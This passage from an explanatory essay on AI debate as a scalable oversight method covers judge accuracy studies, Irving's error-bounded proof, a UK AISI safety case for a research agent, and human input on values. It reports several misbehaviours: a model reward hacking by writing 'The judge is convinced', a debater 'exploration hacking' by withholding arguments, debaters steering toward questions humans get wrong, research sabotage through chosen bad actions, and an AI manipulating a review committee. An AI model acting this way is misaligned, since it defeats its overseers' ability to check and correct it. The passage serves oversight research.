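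Carro and colleagues found more encouraging results. They asked people about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people chose the right statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before, but were still wrong in more than two cases out of five. When a single model argued for one answer, which was equally likely to be right or wrong, accuracy stayed at about 50%.

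Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, also raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When individual judges said they were at least 85% confident, they were right 75% of the time, but these cases made up only about a quarter of all judgements.

In practice, a model will often take the human's place, and results for language models were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance). Carro and colleagues also let panels of models discuss a debate after reading it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. This is worrying for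 HCH, which consists entirely of copies of one person.

Checking the facts independently is not a reliable remedy. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers became more confident in the answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods, not multi-turn debates.

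More turns of debate may make up for some of a judge's weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model that argued alone before an AI judge learned to write things like "The judge is convinced". When the model debated an opponent, a deliberately weakened judge with one added rebuttal led to almost the same accuracy as a stronger judge with no rebuttal.

#### Assuming that people are mostly right

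A theorist could also build human error into the proof. In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. He then lets one debater, Bob, overwrite the human's answers to any set of questions making up at most ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such set of errors.

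The difficulty is which questions "the total" includes. Suppose there are ten million questions that people might ordinarily face, all equally common, and people get one in a thousand wrong, or 10,000 in all. Trained debaters choose questions differently, and they could steer every debate towards those 10,000. The judge would then be wrong every time, even though people answer 99.9% of ordinary questions correctly. Irving points out this gap himself. Designers can observe which questions the trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer those questions well.

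Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without known right answers to compare with. He also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's edits. The questions that bear on Oskar's treatment are a tiny fraction of those people can answer, so Bob could overwrite the answers to all of them, and Alice could never establish anything about Oskar. Irving replied that in some cases a larger team with more expertise and time could supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, he would raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It would set the safety margin by how high ε can go while the system still makes progress, whatever the true error rate is.

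#### Questions nobody has considered before

Dai and Irving had already discussed human input in the comments under the version of the safety case that UK AISI posted online. Dai worried that debaters might lead people, or models that imitate them, into questions unlike any they had met. People can handle such questions by doing philosophy, but that is slow, and they often accept a wrong idea early and are then hard to talk out of it. He thought human philosophy might make progress if left alone but probably couldn't withstand much pressure from systems optimising against it.

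Irving broadly shared the concern but was more hopeful. He compared our moral and philosophical theories to Newton's physics, which is wrong but works well within limits that people began to discover long before they had a replacement. A debater could argue that a question lies outside the range where the theory has been tested, and the system would then decline to answer it. This would make the system less useful, but people could rely on the answers it did give. Dai objected that we can't say exactly where our philosophical theories stop working, and that a wrong theory could be disastrous if the system had adversaries. Irving agreed that his plan would fail if only perfect answers were good enough, for example because several AI systems were competing, but he hoped that this isn't the case.

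Another participant thought they were combining two problems. Some questions have a true answer that is hard to find. This participant believed that others, including much of ethics, have no true answer, and people have to deliberate about what they want. Better judges and longer debates help with the first kind of question, but they can't reduce errors on questions that have no true answer.

### Leaving value questions out

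Buhl and colleagues avoid such questions. Their safety case covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and they restrict the case to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements. One of their examples is how a program that operates a computer should store information for reuse.

Buhl and colleagues make this restriction because they expect people to have less systematic bias on such questions. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists "moral blind spots" among the sources of systematic error in human feedback, along with limited attention and flawed reasoning. Buhl and colleagues think moral and emotional bias probably matters less in AI research, although other reasoning errors will remain. They still expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

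A safety case built the same way for the hospital would cover the question "How likely is Oskar to survive without the bed?" but not "Who should have the bed?"

#### What the case claims

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. The case is that the agent is honest all but a small fraction of the time, and that it can't do unacceptable harm with the few errors that remain. The case doesn't include any claim that the agent shares anyone's values.

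The second half of the argument depends on where the agent works. It runs in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps twelve hours at a time, and then sends out something like a research paper before the developers reset everything. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions in a run and its error rate is one in a thousand. The developers should expect about ten bad actions, and Buhl and colleagues assume each does as much harm as it could. The run is probably safe if sabotaging a piece of research takes at least fifty well-chosen bad actions, but not if it takes only five.

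Before a paper is used, a checker trained through repeated debates considers questions such as whether the paper contains false claims. But a paper can mislead without saying anything false, which is the bridge problem again. UK AISI acknowledges this in the online version. Debating each action the agent takes while preparing the paper would reduce the risk somewhat, but the team expects to need other methods for errors that are harmful only in combination.

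#### What else the case needs

A correct protocol isn't enough, because training also has to find the winning strategies. A model might prevent this by never trying certain arguments, so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater could avoid a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking*. They need a guarantee that it isn't happening, and they have several ideas but no working method.

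One commenter thought this moved most of the difficulty elsewhere. A full solution would ensure that an AI told us everything it knew that we could verify, even a secret password it could never find by trial and error. The commenter doubted that this would be much easier than aligning the AI in the first place.

The developers also have to keep training the agent while they use it, so that its behaviour doesn't drift. This works only if a few mistakes can't do great damage, so the argument fails for an agent that could cause a catastrophe with a single action. Buhl and colleagues also say that, even if everything else succeeds, how far honest answers lead to good actions is an open problem. They do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

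The developers of such a project still make value judgements when they choose which research to do and when they decide which outcomes are "unacceptable". Carl could run the whole programme, and he would get honest answers to his questions and a well-tested guarantee against the outcomes *he* considered unacceptable.

#### Why people may have to be asked again

In a post about *Human-AI Complementarity*, however, Google DeepMind researchers argue that people will have to keep giving input on whether AI systems act according to human values, because those values continue to change. AI may become very good at predicting what people want in unfamiliar situations, but they think it is unlikely to work this out for completely new ones without consulting anyone.

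Accuracy alone may not justify keeping humans involved. The accompanying paper says that if AI by itself consistently beats teams of people and AI, there is little reason to keep people involved in most decisions. It also says researchers will probably find it increasingly hard to show that human raters add anything, since they would need expert answers that are clearly better than the AI's. Values seem to be an exception. Sophie Bridgers, speaking for the authors, argued that a decision no human would endorse, even under the best conditions for thinking about it, by definition doesn't accord with human values.

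A commenter named Charlie accepted that people are the source of information about human values, but not that an AI needs to consult them. He argued that a committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a sufficiently good AI could predict what it would say. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet, and meeting may even be harmful because the AI can manipulate a real committee. He also doubted that better procedures would make people consistent, since their conclusions can depend on what they happen to have read. He preferred to look for a notion of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement.

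Bridgers described a process in which some of the answers don't exist at the start. Selected people would discuss a series of questions, and an AI would turn their answers into a draft constitution and show how it would apply to various cases. The people would criticise the draft, and the AI would point out where their criticisms contradicted what they had said before. Some of them would presumably change their minds. An AI could predict these changes too, but only if it could predict what people will think about examples they haven't yet seen.

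In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add that values depend on context, and ask how talking to AI systems may itself change them. Suppose Ruth judges a thousand cases in spring and consistently favours younger patients. In autumn, after nursing her father through an illness, she no longer thinks age should count. A model trained on her spring verdicts will keep giving the bed to Nadia, and two debaters who use that model to predict Ruth's judgment will agree that she would approve. The hospital would have to ask her to find out that they are wrong.
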